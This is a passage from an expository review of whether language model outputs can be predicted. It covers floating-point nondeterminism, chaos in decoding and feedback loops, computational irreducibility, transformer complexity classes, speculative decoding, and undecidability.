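The rounding errors were no larger where the text differed, but the margin was about 150 times smaller, at 0.039 compared with 5.73. A typical logit differed by about 0.026 between formats, which is enough to reverse the smaller margin only occasionally and the larger one almost never. The exact ratio is uncertain because another measurement in the same paper gives a much smaller typical margin at the steps where the text differed, with exact ties on 30 of the 59 problems, but the pattern is the same.

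Du and colleagues then tried to make the formats agree by recalculating the logits in 32 bits. Doing this only at the roughly 1% of steps with a margin below 0.001 raised agreement from 41% to 63% of problems. Doing it at every step gave 60%, and extending the extra precision to the operation just before the logits gave 44%. These broader changes helped less because they also altered the calculation at steps where the two formats would otherwise have agreed. Extra precision couldn't remove every disagreement, because converting the stored weights from one format to another rounds the weights themselves. Even with all the arithmetic in 32 bits, models stored in the two formats agreed on only 88% of the problems.

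Different text often led to the same result. On one set of programming problems, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote identical text in bfloat16 and float16 only 26.2% of the time, but its programs passed or failed alike on 97.6% of the problems. On maths, however, the same model got 9 of 100 problems right only in bfloat16 and 10 others right only in float16. Its scores were 27% and 28%, so the totals alone would not have shown these changes.

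### Jumps and plateaus inside the network

In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) studied the computation before the model chooses a token. They made tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt and measured how far the network's final internal values moved. They tested 100 prompts from each of two datasets on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 10 from each on GPT-OSS-20B, which they had to run on an ordinary processor.

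Researchers found three regimes, depending on the size of the change to the input. The smallest changes disappear in rounding and leave the output identical to the last bit. Somewhat larger changes set off rounding errors that grow through the layers, and the output jumps erratically. Still larger changes outweigh the rounding errors, and the network responds smoothly. When the researchers increased a change in tiny steps, the typical step had no effect, while a few caused jumps that were enormous relative to the step.

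These jumps were still small in absolute terms. On the ordinary prompts, the average logit margin was between about 0.5 and 1, and it hardly changed. To see an effect on the next token, the researchers had to construct a near-tie by altering the internal representation of the prompt "The capital of France is" until the two leading tokens had almost equal logits. They then tested a grid of about 40,000 points around it, all within 0.00000001 in either direction. The winning token differed between neighbouring points roughly 16% of the time, and the map of winning tokens consisted of around 800 separate patches.

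A map like this mostly shows the effect of rounding near a tie, so it is weaker evidence for chaos than it looks. When Islam and colleagues averaged the results of about 100 runs with tiny random changes added, their estimate of the network's sensitivity fell from over 900 to about 600. The value calculated from the network's derivative is 615, so the excess came from rounding rather than from the function that the weights define. With 64-bit numbers, the three regimes remained but shifted to much smaller changes.

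The paper also suggests that such instability explains a significant share of the failures in systems where several language models work together. Its experiments don't test this, since they use single models that don't exchange messages.

### Sudden divergence in a reasoning model

In a chaotic system, the distance between two runs should grow smoothly and exponentially at first. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) looked for this pattern in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes a chain of thought. They slightly changed the numbers representing the prompt, generated text with greedy decoding, and tracked the distance between the internal values of the two runs.

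In about 90% of the pairs, both runs chose the same tokens at first, and the distance between them sometimes shrank, which gives a negative Lyapunov exponent. Then one token differed and the distance rose sharply to its maximum. An exponential curve fitted these measurements poorly, so the researchers also counted the tokens before the first difference as a more robust measure of sensitivity.

They also limited how many tokens the model could attend to. With a window of a single token, the change in the prompt couldn't affect later tokens, and the text never differed. With a very small window, the runs differed almost at once. With a medium-sized window, they often never differed, because both runs had filled the window with identical tokens by the time the altered prompt dropped out of it. With a large window, the prompt stayed in the window and the runs differed after a delay. The difference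 therefore persists in the information that attention takes from earlier tokens, even while the text is identical.

Jaca and colleagues conclude that the model operates near the edge of chaos. Their results show strong sensitivity to small differences, but they fit a simpler description at least as well, in which a small error persists until two options are so nearly tied that the error changes which one the model picks.

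The two descriptions differ in how much extra precision helps. In a chaotic system, making the initial error eight times smaller delays the divergence by only ln 8 / λ steps. If divergence depends on meeting a near-tie, and very small margins are about equally common at every size, an error eight times smaller flips about one eighth as many tokens. Khatri's measurements of batch size, described earlier, are close to the second pattern, since float16, which is eight times finer than bfloat16, changed a token about one seventh as often. This rough comparison suggests that more precise arithmetic can improve the repeatability of ordinary text far more than that of a truly chaotic system.

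### A loop that can be chaotic

The best evidence of chaos comes from experimental methods that feed a blend of all the candidate tokens back into the model at each step, whereas ordinary text generation chooses one. If the model gives "is" a probability of 70% and "was" 30%, its next input is 0.7 times the list of numbers that represents "is" plus 0.3 times the list for "was". Small differences can then grow gradually, because they aren't erased by the choice of a single token.

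Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied such a loop in fifteen models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by one blended token x, and its output replaces that token:

x_next = Σ_i p_i(x) · e_i

Here p_i(x) is the probability of token i and e_i is the list of numbers that represents that token. Jones states that this loop is a different system from ordinary generation, which appends each chosen token to a growing text. He varied the temperature and a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the network's internal values. Depending on these settings, the loop either repeated a short phrase such as "is it" forever or wandered without a detectable pattern. In one detailed map of the smallest model, 30% of the settings produced chaos by his test.

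He then ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how the computer grouped the calculations into batches. By the end, the two runs had different most likely tokens in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the periodic ones. The chaotic runs separated at about the time the Lyapunov exponent implies. This matches the theory well, since a periodic loop pulls nearby states back towards it and so shrinks rounding errors, while a chaotic loop magnifies them. In bfloat16, rounding errors are so large that the two runs separated within a step or two in almost every loop, including the periodic ones.

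Chaos did not make everything about these loops hard to predict. For certain settings, a repeating loop disappears, but the system still lingers near where it used to be, much as a ball slows down on an almost level stretch of a slope. Near such a point, Jones reduced the 896 numbers in the loop's state to a single number u that follows a simple rule:

u_next = u + aε + bu²

where ε is how far the setting is past the point at which the loop disappears, and a and b come from the network's derivatives. For one loop, the rule implied a delay of 144 rounds at ε = 0.000003 and 14 rounds at ε = 0.0001, and both were exactly right. Jones then wrote down forecasts for four other such points before running the tests. A version of the rule that treats the steps as a smooth flow came within one round in 42 of 48 cases. The other six delays were 3% to 5% shorter than forecast. In the first half of the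 tests this version was only his secondary forecast, but the primary one did almost as well there, with 23 of 24.

He also proved that some repeating loops exist. The proofs use interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a range certain to contain the exact value, so rounding can't invalidate the result. They cover the full network of the smallest model and show that it has an eight-step loop that attracts all sufficiently close states. So one can prove something about how a model with half a billion parameters behaves however long it runs, at least in this artificial setting.

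Finally, a chaotic state doesn't always produce unpredictable text. Along one line of settings, Jones found 182 chaotic loops. In 65 of them, the most likely tokens formed a phrase that repeated exactly for all 2,000 steps he measured, while their probabilities kept changing without repeating.

### Whether chaos is a fundamental limit

Errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially, but only if there is an error to begin with. The argument from chaos to a fundamental limit, which concludes that nobody can predict a language model far ahead, therefore fails for a predictor that has an exact copy of the starting state and does the same arithmetic. For that predictor, δ(0) is 0, and 0 · e^(λt) is 0 however large λ is. In the multiply-by-ten example, someone who knows all eight digits can predict every step.

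Anyone with access to a language model can make such a copy, and Jones tested what happens when they do. He ran each loop twice, keeping the shapes of the matrices fixed so that the computer added everything in the same order. The two runs were identical to the last bit for all 384 chaotic and periodic loops, and for another 64 that he couldn't classify.

Strictly speaking, a digital model can't be chaotic forever, because it has only finitely many possible states. A greedy decoder with a vocabulary of V tokens and a context window of the last L tokens has V^L possible windows, and each window determines the next token and therefore the next window. After at most V^L steps some window must recur, and from then on the text repeats. With a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three, this happens within eight steps. Any numbers the program has stored from earlier tokens are also part of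 its state, but they have a limited number of digits, so the same reasoning applies. The eight-digit number in the earlier example likewise reaches 0 after eight steps and stays there.

The guarantee that the output eventually repeats rules out endless chaos in the mathematical sense, but it doesn't help a forecaster. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 tokens allow 10^5000 possible windows, so a real answer ends long before any repetition is guaranteed. An exact copy of the model is more useful, although it has to go through every step that the original does.

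Chaos therefore limits only someone who lacks part of the specification, such as an auditor who reruns a logged conversation without knowing which number format the original run used. Getting the missing information could in principle remove the limit.

### The case for real indeterminism

Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* (2025), think that some of the unpredictability is real. They argue that the result of a sum depends on the order of addition, that large parallel computers don't always add in the same order, and that deep networks amplify the resulting differences chaotically. If so, nobody could exactly repeat the path of a conversation with a large model. They compare this to mortality, because they see a process that can't be restored exactly as more like a living thing than like ordinary software. They suggest that this unrepeatability might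 even be necessary for genuine novelty and meaning.

Their case is most plausible for a very large service. If a model runs on thousands of devices, synchronizing them all may be impractical, and the makeup of each batch depends on when many people send their requests. The weights don't contain that information, and nobody could collect it before the requests arrive.

But this unpredictability comes from the users and machines around the model. Karelin and colleagues call it intrinsic, but they acknowledge that people can trace its origin and that deterministic methods exist, though these are usually slower. Thinking Machines Lab found that a typical forward pass adds numbers in a fixed order once the batch is fixed, which also weakens Karelin and colleagues' second premise.

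They also propose a test for whether randomness matters to a system: if removing it doesn't affect the system's behaviour, it has no constructive role. Batch-invariant kernels remove this noise, and the drawback their developers report is slower speed, so the noise seems to have no constructive role in current models. A model that samples its tokens does use randomness constructively, but the random numbers usually come from a seed that anyone can save.

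### Whether larger models are more sensitive

If sensitivity grew steadily with the number of parameters, that would be another reason to attribute the unpredictability to size. Karelin and colleagues say that unexplained variation is especially noticeable in larger and more capable models, but that its causes are hard to identify when developers keep the models' details private. Larger models also tend to run on more devices, so rounding can vary in more places even if a large model amplifies errors no more than a small one does.

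Jones's measurements don't show a steady trend with model size. Without steering, Qwen2.5-14B was chaotic at more temperatures than the 7-billion-parameter version on all eight of his test prompts. Within the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families, though, the larger models tended to damp a change in the blended token more strongly. With steering, 20.8% of the settings he mapped for Llama-3.3-70B were chaotic, but he confirmed chaos in only six of 1,024 settings for the slightly larger Qwen2.5-72B. He mapped different ranges of settings for each model, so these shares can't be used to rank the models, but they show that chaos doesn't disappear at 70 billion parameters.

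The evidence on size is weaker for ordinary text. Du and colleagues found that the logit margin predicted a changed token better than the number of layers did. Training may matter more than size. Models trained to reason step by step agreed across number formats less often than other models of the same size, by 10 to 15 percentage points, and their reasoning contains more close choices between tokens. Islam and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B had larger stable regions than the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, but the two models also differ in design, and 20 prompts are too few to separate the effects. Jaca and colleagues leave the effect of size to future work.

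### What sensitivity does to approximate explanations

An explanation that only approximates a model has the same problem as a forecaster with an imperfect measurement. To predict a whole answer, it must rank the top two tokens correctly at every step, so its error must always be smaller than the gap between their logits. Changing the number format shifted each of TinyLlama's logits by about 0.026, which was enough to change more than half of its answers. The replacement models used in circuit tracing are far less precise than that. Even much better ones would probably predict the beginning of a long answer and then diverge from it.

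Errors build up like this only if the predictor has to rely on its own earlier guesses. Jones used 128 addition problems to test the effect of resetting the errors, with a method that feeds blended tokens back into the model. Changing the batch altered 47% of the answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 41% from a 7-billion-parameter one. The figures fell to 0.8% and zero when he replaced the stored values and logits before every step with those from a reference run, so that no error could carry over.

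Predictions from an approximate explanation could stay close to the model's output if someone corrected them at each step using the token the model actually chose. But the explanation would then predict only one token ahead, and someone would still have to run the model to get those tokens. Predicting the exact wording of a long answer in advance would require an explanation almost as precise as the model's own arithmetic.

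## Whether there is any shortcut to running the model

An exact copy of a language model can predict its output, but only by doing the same computation. Predicting the output with much less computation requires a shortcut, and for some very simple programs nobody has found one. Wolfram believes that most programs with complicated behaviour have no shortcut, a property he calls computational irreducibility. If trained networks have this property, better interpretability tools won't let us predict a model's exact output with much less computation.

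### Rule 30

Wolfram's best-known example is Rule 30, a cellular automaton. It consists of a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), and a rule for computing the next row. A cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours:

| Left, centre and right cell | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour of the centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

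The second line, read as a binary number, is 30, which gives the rule its name. A single black cell develops like this:

| Row | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 |
| 2 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 110010001 |
| 5 | 11011110111 |

The colours of the middle cell begin 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and look random however far one continues. Row n has 2n + 1 cells, so computing row 1,000 takes just over a million updates, and nobody knows a general way to skip the earlier rows.

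Rule 90 is just as short and does have a shortcut. It makes a cell black if its two neighbours have different colours, which gives the rows 1, 101, 10001, 1010101 and 100000001. Whenever the row number is a power of two, only the two end cells are black, so anyone can write down row 1,048,576 without computing the million rows before it.

Wolfram claims in *A New Kind of Science* that predicting an irreducible system takes almost as many steps as the system itself takes. He bases this on his Principle of Computational Equivalence. He argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that a predictor could jump ahead only if its computations were more sophisticated than the system's, which the principle rules out. The principle is an unproven hypothesis. It also doesn't settle how quickly a system can be predicted, because even if two computers can run all the same programs, one may use a faster method than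 the other for the same task.

### What "no shortcut" would have to mean

The idea that a process has no shortcut is hard to make precise. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, begin with the version on which the only way to reach step n is to go through all the earlier steps. This is too strict, because a program could compute Rule 30 with black and white swapped and swap them back at the end. It would never produce the original earlier rows, but it wouldn't save any work.

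Whether a shortcut exists depends on how much faster it has to be. Zwirn and Delahaye use Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape. One can speed up almost any Turing machine by a constant factor, for example by packing several tape cells into one symbol, so a shortcut has to be faster by more than a constant factor.

A single result, such as a model's reply to one prompt, can't be irreducible, because a program that already contains the result can print it immediately. Only a family of results can be irreducible, such as the colour of the middle cell in row n for every n.

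We can call that colour f(n). Zwirn and Delahaye consider machines that compute f(1), f(2) and so on in order up to f(n). The fastest such machine takes time T(n). Another machine is an approximation of this process if, while computing f(n), it writes down data r_1, r_2 and so on, and a single fixed program can convert each r_i into f(i) in much less than the average time per value, T(i)/i. The colour-swapping program qualifies because converting its middle cell takes one step. They call f computationally irreducible if every machine that computes f(n) for all n is an approximation in this sense. Every possible method then has to produce all the earlier values, or data that can quickly be converted into them.

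An irreducible function provably has no substantial shortcut. Any machine that computes f(n) can be modified to convert each r_i into f(i) as it runs. The modified machine computes all the values in order, so it needs at least about T(n) steps. The conversions add far fewer than T(n) steps, so the original machine must also need at least about T(n).

Nobody has proved that any particular process meets this definition. Zwirn and Delahaye list candidates, including Rule 30, the nth prime number and the powers of 2 in decimal notation. The powers of 2 look like a poor candidate. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, points out that one can compute powers of 3 without computing all the smaller ones. For example, squaring 3 three times gives 9, 81 and then 6,561, which is 3^8, and skips four of the powers in between. The same method works for powers of 2. Krumm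 and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, add that the definition depends on many detailed choices, so it isn't clear how many functions satisfy it.

Zwirn and Delahaye prove a weaker claim, that nobody can greatly speed up a universal machine, which is a machine that can run any program. Their proof uses the fact that some problems take a Turing machine more than n² steps but no more than about n² log² n on an input of length n. No shortcut therefore works for all programs, but any given program, including Rule 30 or a particular language model, might still have one.

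### A search for shortcuts in tiny machines

If irreducibility exists, it doesn't seem to require a large program. Rule 110 has a table as short as Rule 30's, and Zwirn and Delahaye cite a proof that Rule 110 can carry out any computation. So if some computation has no shortcut, Rule 110 can perform it from the right starting row.

Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, looked for irreducibility in small programs. They tested every Turing machine with three states and two symbols, almost 3 million in all, each defined by six instructions. They ran each machine on the inputs 0 to 20 and stopped any run that took more than 1,000 steps.

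They then tried to fill in the missing results with software that looks for the formula behind a sequence of whole numbers. Given the outputs 3, 6, 9 and 12, for instance, it would predict 15 next. They counted a prediction as successful only if the output, running time and amount of tape used all matched a longer run of the machine.

The researchers narrowed the set to 1,684 machines, partly by dropping one of each pair that did the same computation. After an improved second attempt, the software had failed on eight of them, or 0.47%. The researchers could complete those eight only by running them, and the longest run took 894 million steps. In a random sample of 30,955 four-state machines, the first attempt failed on 69.

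The eight failures are weak evidence of irreducibility, because they may only show the limits of the software. Zenil and colleagues print the outputs of one of the eight, which begin 21, 43, 1,367, 2,735, 1,398,111 and 2,796,223, and they blame the failure on how fast the numbers grow. But the sequence has an obvious pattern in binary. There, 21 is 10101, 1,367 is 10101010111 and 1,398,111 is 101010101010101011111, so the alternating part gets longer and the final run of ones grows from one to three to five. Every second output is one more than double the output before it, and the others follow the formula

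a_k = (2^m + 2^(2k−1) − 3) / 3, where m = 2^(k+1) + 2k

The formula gives (64 + 2 − 3)/3 = 21 for k = 1 and (4,096 + 8 − 3)/3 = 1,367 for k = 2. Together with the doubling rule, it reproduces all eleven outputs in the paper, the last of which has 42 digits. So this machine's output seems to have a shortcut after all.

A process can look irreducible only because of the way someone has written it down. Zenil and colleagues noticed this problem themselves, after converting their machines' binary outputs to decimal made some simple patterns look complicated. Zwirn mentions a similar case, in which researchers rewrote a game with reducible rules in an equivalent form that appeared irreducible. Trained networks pose the same problem, since the circle in the modular addition network is not visible in a list of its weights.

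### Wolfram's argument about trained networks

Wolfram studied machine learning in systems small enough to draw. In one, every cell in a grid follows either Rule 4, which produces simple patterns, or Rule 146, which usually produces random-looking ones. The goal was a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. Wolfram trained the system by switching the rule for one random cell at a time and keeping any change that didn't make the result worse.

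The method found solutions easily. Different random changes led to different solutions, and most of them looked like complicated behaviour that happened to last 50 steps. A person can build a much simpler solution by putting a single Rule 146 cell in the right place, but training normally doesn't find it. Wolfram also trained a similar grid to compute a simple mathematical function. This took 50,000 attempted changes, and again he saw no recognisable mechanism.

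Wolfram compares the result to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around. The builder can explain the wall's pattern only by saying that those stones were there and they fitted. Wolfram also thinks that forcing a network to be understandable would prevent it from using irreducible computation and so make it much less capable.

Wolfram's experiments show convincingly that training can find a complicated solution even when a simple one exists. They don't show that the complicated solutions are irreducible, because his evidence is mainly that pictures of them look complicated. The decimal outputs of the three-state machine also looked complicated. Researchers found the circle in the modular addition network only after analysing the weights in detail, and Wolfram doesn't report a comparable analysis of his grids.

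An irreducible mechanism can also have predictable results. Anyone who knows what Wolfram trained the first grid to do can predict that its pattern will disappear after 50 steps, even without knowing how the grid does this. Similarly, a language model's mechanism matters mainly for predicting its mistakes and exact wording.

### One forward pass is a shallow computation

Complexity theory can say more about shortcuts for language models, because it studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the length of the input, n. Researchers often describe that work as a circuit of simple gates that compute functions such as AND, OR and NOT. The number of gates measures the total work. The depth, which is the longest chain of gates from input to output, measures how long the computation takes if all gates that are ready can work at once. The argument about language models involves three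 classes of yes-or-no problems:

| Class | What is enough to solve its problems |
|---|---|
| TC0 | A circuit whose depth stays the same however long the input is |
| NC | A circuit whose depth grows no faster than a fixed power of log n |
| P | An ordinary program whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n |

In TC0 and NC, the number of gates must also grow no faster than a fixed power of n. TC0 circuits may include majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. A majority gate can determine in one step whether a candidate won more than half the votes in an election, however many people voted.

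NC problems take slightly longer in parallel. For example, if 1,000 envelopes each contain the number of the next envelope to open, one person following the trail might have to open them all in turn. With one helper per envelope, each helper can replace the number in their envelope with the number in the envelope it points to, so that every envelope now points two places ahead. After the next round each points four places ahead, then eight, and ten rounds cover the whole trail. So some tasks that seem to require one step after another can be done much faster in parallel.

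Every problem in TC0 is in NC, and every problem in NC is in P. Most computer scientists believe that P also contains problems outside NC, which would mean that some problems are inherently sequential, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has even proved that TC0 and P are different.

Kolaitis and Sengupta review proofs that a transformer that answers in a single forward pass can solve only problems in TC0. These proofs replace each part of the network with a small circuit and connect the circuits. Attention averages numbers from all n tokens, which circuits with majority gates can do at a fixed depth. The number of layers is also fixed, so the whole circuit's depth doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. The proofs assume that the number of digits in each number the network uses grows only in proportion to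 log n.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) attributes this limitation to the design that lets transformers run easily on many processors at once. Because of that design, an exact copy of the model with enough processors can compute a single token in a fixed number of parallel steps, so a single token needs no parallel shortcut.

### Why a chain of thought may have no parallel shortcut

When a model writes a chain of thought, each token depends on the ones before it, so the model can't compute them all at once. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show that transformers gain little or no computational power from intermediate tokens if the number of tokens grows only like log n, where n is the length of the input. If the number can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

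To prove this, they designed a transformer that imitates a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps, recording what the machine wrote on its tape and which way it moved. The transformer has no tape, so it must work out from earlier tokens which symbol the machine would read next. It adds up the moves to find the machine's current position, then finds the machine's last visit to that position and looks up what the machine wrote there. For example, if the machine starts at position 0 and moves right, right and left, it is back at position 1, so the transformer looks up what the machine wrote on its first visit there.

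*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that a transformer that writes T tokens can imitate any circuit with T gates, even if the number of digits in its calculations stays fixed.

Merrill and Sabharwal's result leads to an argument against a general shortcut:

1. Some problems in P are P-complete, which means that circuits like those in NC can translate any other problem in P into them. One example is deciding whether a set of if-then rules and facts contains a contradiction.
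2. Some transformer solves this problem with a chain of thought whose length grows as a fixed power of n.
3. Suppose an NC circuit could predict that transformer's final answer for every prompt.
4. The circuit would then solve a P-complete problem, and with the translations it would solve every problem in P.
5. P and NC would therefore be equal, which most computer scientists don't believe.

If P and NC differ, at least one transformer has no fast parallel predictor that works for all prompts. That transformer doesn't need to be large. As prompts get longer, its chain of thought and number of digits grow, but its number of layers stays the same. The difficulty comes from the number of steps that must be done in order, which supports the view that the number of parameters isn't the only obstacle.

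The conclusion leaves open the possibility of predicting a language model's output faster than by running it. It depends on the unproved belief that P and NC differ, and it concerns only the worst case, so a predictor could fail on a few strange prompts and work on all the others. It also applies only as prompts grow without limit, while real models have a maximum length.

Merrill and Sabharwal also chose the transformer's weights by hand and used a slightly idealised form of attention. Training might never produce such a model. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that a central challenge for the field is connecting these worst-case results to the behaviour of trained models.

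Finally, the argument is about parallel time and doesn't rule out a large reduction in total work. The transformer in the proof allows such a reduction. If it writes a million tokens, each of which attends to all the earlier ones, it makes about 500 billion comparisons in every attention head, while the Turing machine it imitates takes only a million steps. Someone who knew what the transformer was doing could run the Turing machine instead and get the same answer with a tiny fraction of the arithmetic. Understanding a model's mechanism can therefore provide a shortcut even when the steps still have to happen one after another.

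### How much of the output is cheap to guess

Generating a chain of thought takes one forward pass per token, but checking a finished one takes only a single pass. That pass computes the token that greedy decoding would select at every position, given the text before it. If all of these tokens match the text, greedy decoding would have produced exactly that text.

Speculative decoding uses this to save time, with the small draft model guessing and the large model checking. In each round, the large model keeps the guesses up to the first mismatch and then adds a token of its own. If the draft model guesses k tokens, and each is right with an independent chance α, an average round produces

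1 + α + α² + … + α^k

tokens. For k = 4, this gives:

| Chance that a guess is right | Tokens per round | Rounds for 1,000 tokens | Chance of guessing 10 tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 516 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 2.3 | 434 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 3.4 | 297 | 11% |
| 95% | 4.5 | 221 | 60% |

In Abdellatif's 2026 tests, the large model consistently accepted more than one guess per round only on chat prompts. According to the formula, an average of one accepted guess per round means that each guess has about a 52% chance of being right if the draft model guesses four tokens ahead, or 62% if it guesses two. The draft model could also offer alternatives, so its single best guess was probably right less often. This suggests that on most kinds of prompt, a model about a sixth of the size could correctly guess very roughly half of the large model's tokens. A better draft model would presumably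 guess more, so this is only a lower limit on how much of the output can be predicted with little computation.

The draft model does this well only because the large model corrects it after every mistake. The last column of the table shows how quickly the draft model's chances fall without those corrections. Acceptance rates therefore show that a shortcut can predict many individual tokens, given the text so far, but not that it can predict whole answers.

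Wolfram got similarly mixed results when he tested whether a neural network could predict a cellular automaton. The network had 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters, and he trained it on 32 million examples. It was mostly right where the automaton's behaviour was simple, but often only vaguely right where it was complicated, and small errors spoiled everything that followed. More training helped, but the improvement seemed to level off. Wolfram couldn't rule out a later breakthrough, and one network's failure doesn't prove that no shortcut exists.

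### Predicting the outline without the details

A shortcut may predict a process's broad features even when none can predict its details. In 2004, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for such features in cellular automata by replacing each group of cells with a single larger cell, a method called coarse-graining. According to Zenil and colleagues, Israeli and Goldenfeld found predictable large-scale properties even in some automata that are thought to be irreducible.

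Rule 146, one of the two rules in Wolfram's grid, shows how this can work. It makes a cell black if the cell and its neighbours were 111, 100 or 001 in the previous row, where 1 is black. Three adjacent cells can all be black only if the five cells above them were all black, which in turn requires nine black cells three rows up. So if we divide each row into blocks of three cells and call a block solid when all three are black, a block is solid only if it and the blocks on both sides of it were solid three rows earlier.

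The blocks therefore follow a simple rule of their own. After 300 rows, a block is solid if and only if the 201 blocks centred on it were all solid at the start, so its state can be determined without computing the rows in between. In a random starting row, 201 solid blocks together are so unlikely that one can safely predict there will be no solid blocks by then. But this prediction gives almost no information about which individual cells will be black.

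Coarse-graining doesn't always help. Zwirn reports that Rule 30 seems impossible to coarse-grain, and Zenil and colleagues say the method reveals little about it.

Some features of a language model's output are also more stable than its exact wording. In tests by Xin and colleagues, server load changed the wording far more often than the final answer. Many different texts lead to the same answer, so a method that predicts only the answer can ignore most of the details. A shortcut to the answer is therefore more plausible than a shortcut to the full text, though it is not guaranteed.

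### A limit on knowledge or a price

Even if there were no shortcut to running a model, someone could still predict its output by running a copy, and on faster hardware the copy could finish before the original.

Krumm and Müller use a thought experiment about free will to separate knowing an outcome from knowing it early. They imagine scanning the home and brain of a cook called John and simulating them to predict his breakfast. If the simulation is slow, they can lock the computer in a safe the night before and open the safe after he has eaten. The prediction is just as correct if it finishes after breakfast, so irreducibility can delay a prediction without making the outcome unknowable.

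The lack of a shortcut is a small obstacle to predicting the output for a single prompt if the predictor can already run the model. It becomes a serious obstacle to predicting what the model will do on every possible prompt. There are 10^50 possible prompts of ten tokens, so a computer that tested a billion prompts a second would need more than 10^33 years to test them all. A predictor with unlimited resources could still do it, so this is a limit on predictors with realistic resources.

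Even this practical limit applies only if the property has no shortcut. If the software always removes a certain token, we know that the model will never write it, and we don't have to run the model on every prompt to check. Similarly, we can find out whether a block in Rule 146 will be solid without computing 300 rows. However, some questions about programs that can run forever can't be answered with any amount of computation.

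## Undecidable questions, self-defeating predictions and more capable systems

Some questions are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer every case of them correctly, however fast the computer. The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Turing proved in 1936 that it is undecidable. If some questions about language models are also undecidable, there is a limit on predicting the models that has nothing to do with their size.

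Two other arguments would also apply to a predictor with unlimited computing power. One involves a model that acts contrary to any forecast of its behaviour, and the other involves a model more capable than the person trying to predict it.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Suppose someone wrote a checker that always solved the halting problem. We could then build a program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D loops forever if the checker's answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever the checker answered about it, so the checker is wrong about D. A checker that is always right therefore can't exist.

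Rice's theorem extends this result to any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property depends on what a program outputs and not on how its code is written. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints "221 is prime". To find out whether a program M stops on some input, we could write a new program that runs M on that input, discards M's output, and then prints "221 is prime". The new program prints the sentence exactly when M stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

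The theorem rules out a single method that is right about all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular program or write a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, uses a similar argument to conclude that no computable procedure can "soundly and completely" certify that a system has artificial general intelligence. A sound procedure never certifies a system that lacks the property, and a complete one certifies every system that has it. A sound but incomplete procedure could still certify some systems correctly.

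### Language models that can run any program

Rice's theorem is about all possible programs, but people usually want to predict one particular model. The same undecidability applies to that model only if it can imitate any program when given the right input.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that an existing model can do this. They used a Lag system, a very simple kind of computer that works on a string of symbols. At each step it looks up a rule for the first two symbols, adds the rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. If the string is ABA and the rule for AB gives C, the new string is BAC. Schuurmans and colleagues built a Lag system with 2,027 rules that can carry out any computation, and wrote a system prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro, using greedy decoding, applied every rule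 correctly. A computer that repeatedly gives the model the next two symbols and stores its output can therefore run any program, though very slowly. In their construction, moving a marker one place to the right along a string of 1,000 symbols takes nearly a billion steps.

In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Schuurmans and two other researchers reduced the list to 1,857 rules and got the same result with a Llama 4 model that anyone can download. They had first used a later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but outsiders could no longer check that result after Google withdrew the model. The proof assumes that the model applies each rule the same way every time. On an ordinary server, when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference could change which one the model picks and corrupt the whole computation.

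They also got the result with untrained networks. They kept each network's random weights fixed and trained only a codebook, which translates each symbol into a list of numbers that the network takes as input. They tried 30 sets of random weights for each of three types of network, and every network succeeded once its lists were 64 numbers long. This success probably depends largely on the codebook. It contains about 16,000 numbers, and writing out the outputs of all 1,857 rules takes only about 15,000 bits, so it has ample room to store the rules. Even so, the result shows that universal computation doesn't require a large or trained network, so it can't explain why large trained models are harder to predict than small ones.

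### What is undecidable and what is not

Universal computation requires unlimited memory, which a language model lacks. The model receives only its instructions and two symbols at a time, while the program around it stores the string, which can grow without limit. Of the 1,857 rules, all but 14 add one symbol as the system deletes another, so the string stays the same length. The other 14 add two symbols and make it longer. The system has 249 symbols, so without those 14 rules a string of n symbols could take only 249^n forms. Anyone could then decide in principle whether the system would ever stop, by running it until it stopped or repeated an earlier string.

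With unlimited storage, some questions about a single model become undecidable. No algorithm can determine, for every starting string, whether the model will ever write a certain symbol if it runs forever. If the model does write the symbol, running it for long enough will show this, but the symbol's absence after a million steps doesn't prove that it will never appear.

The undecidable question is therefore a property prediction about output of unlimited length, not a question about the model's next thousand tokens.

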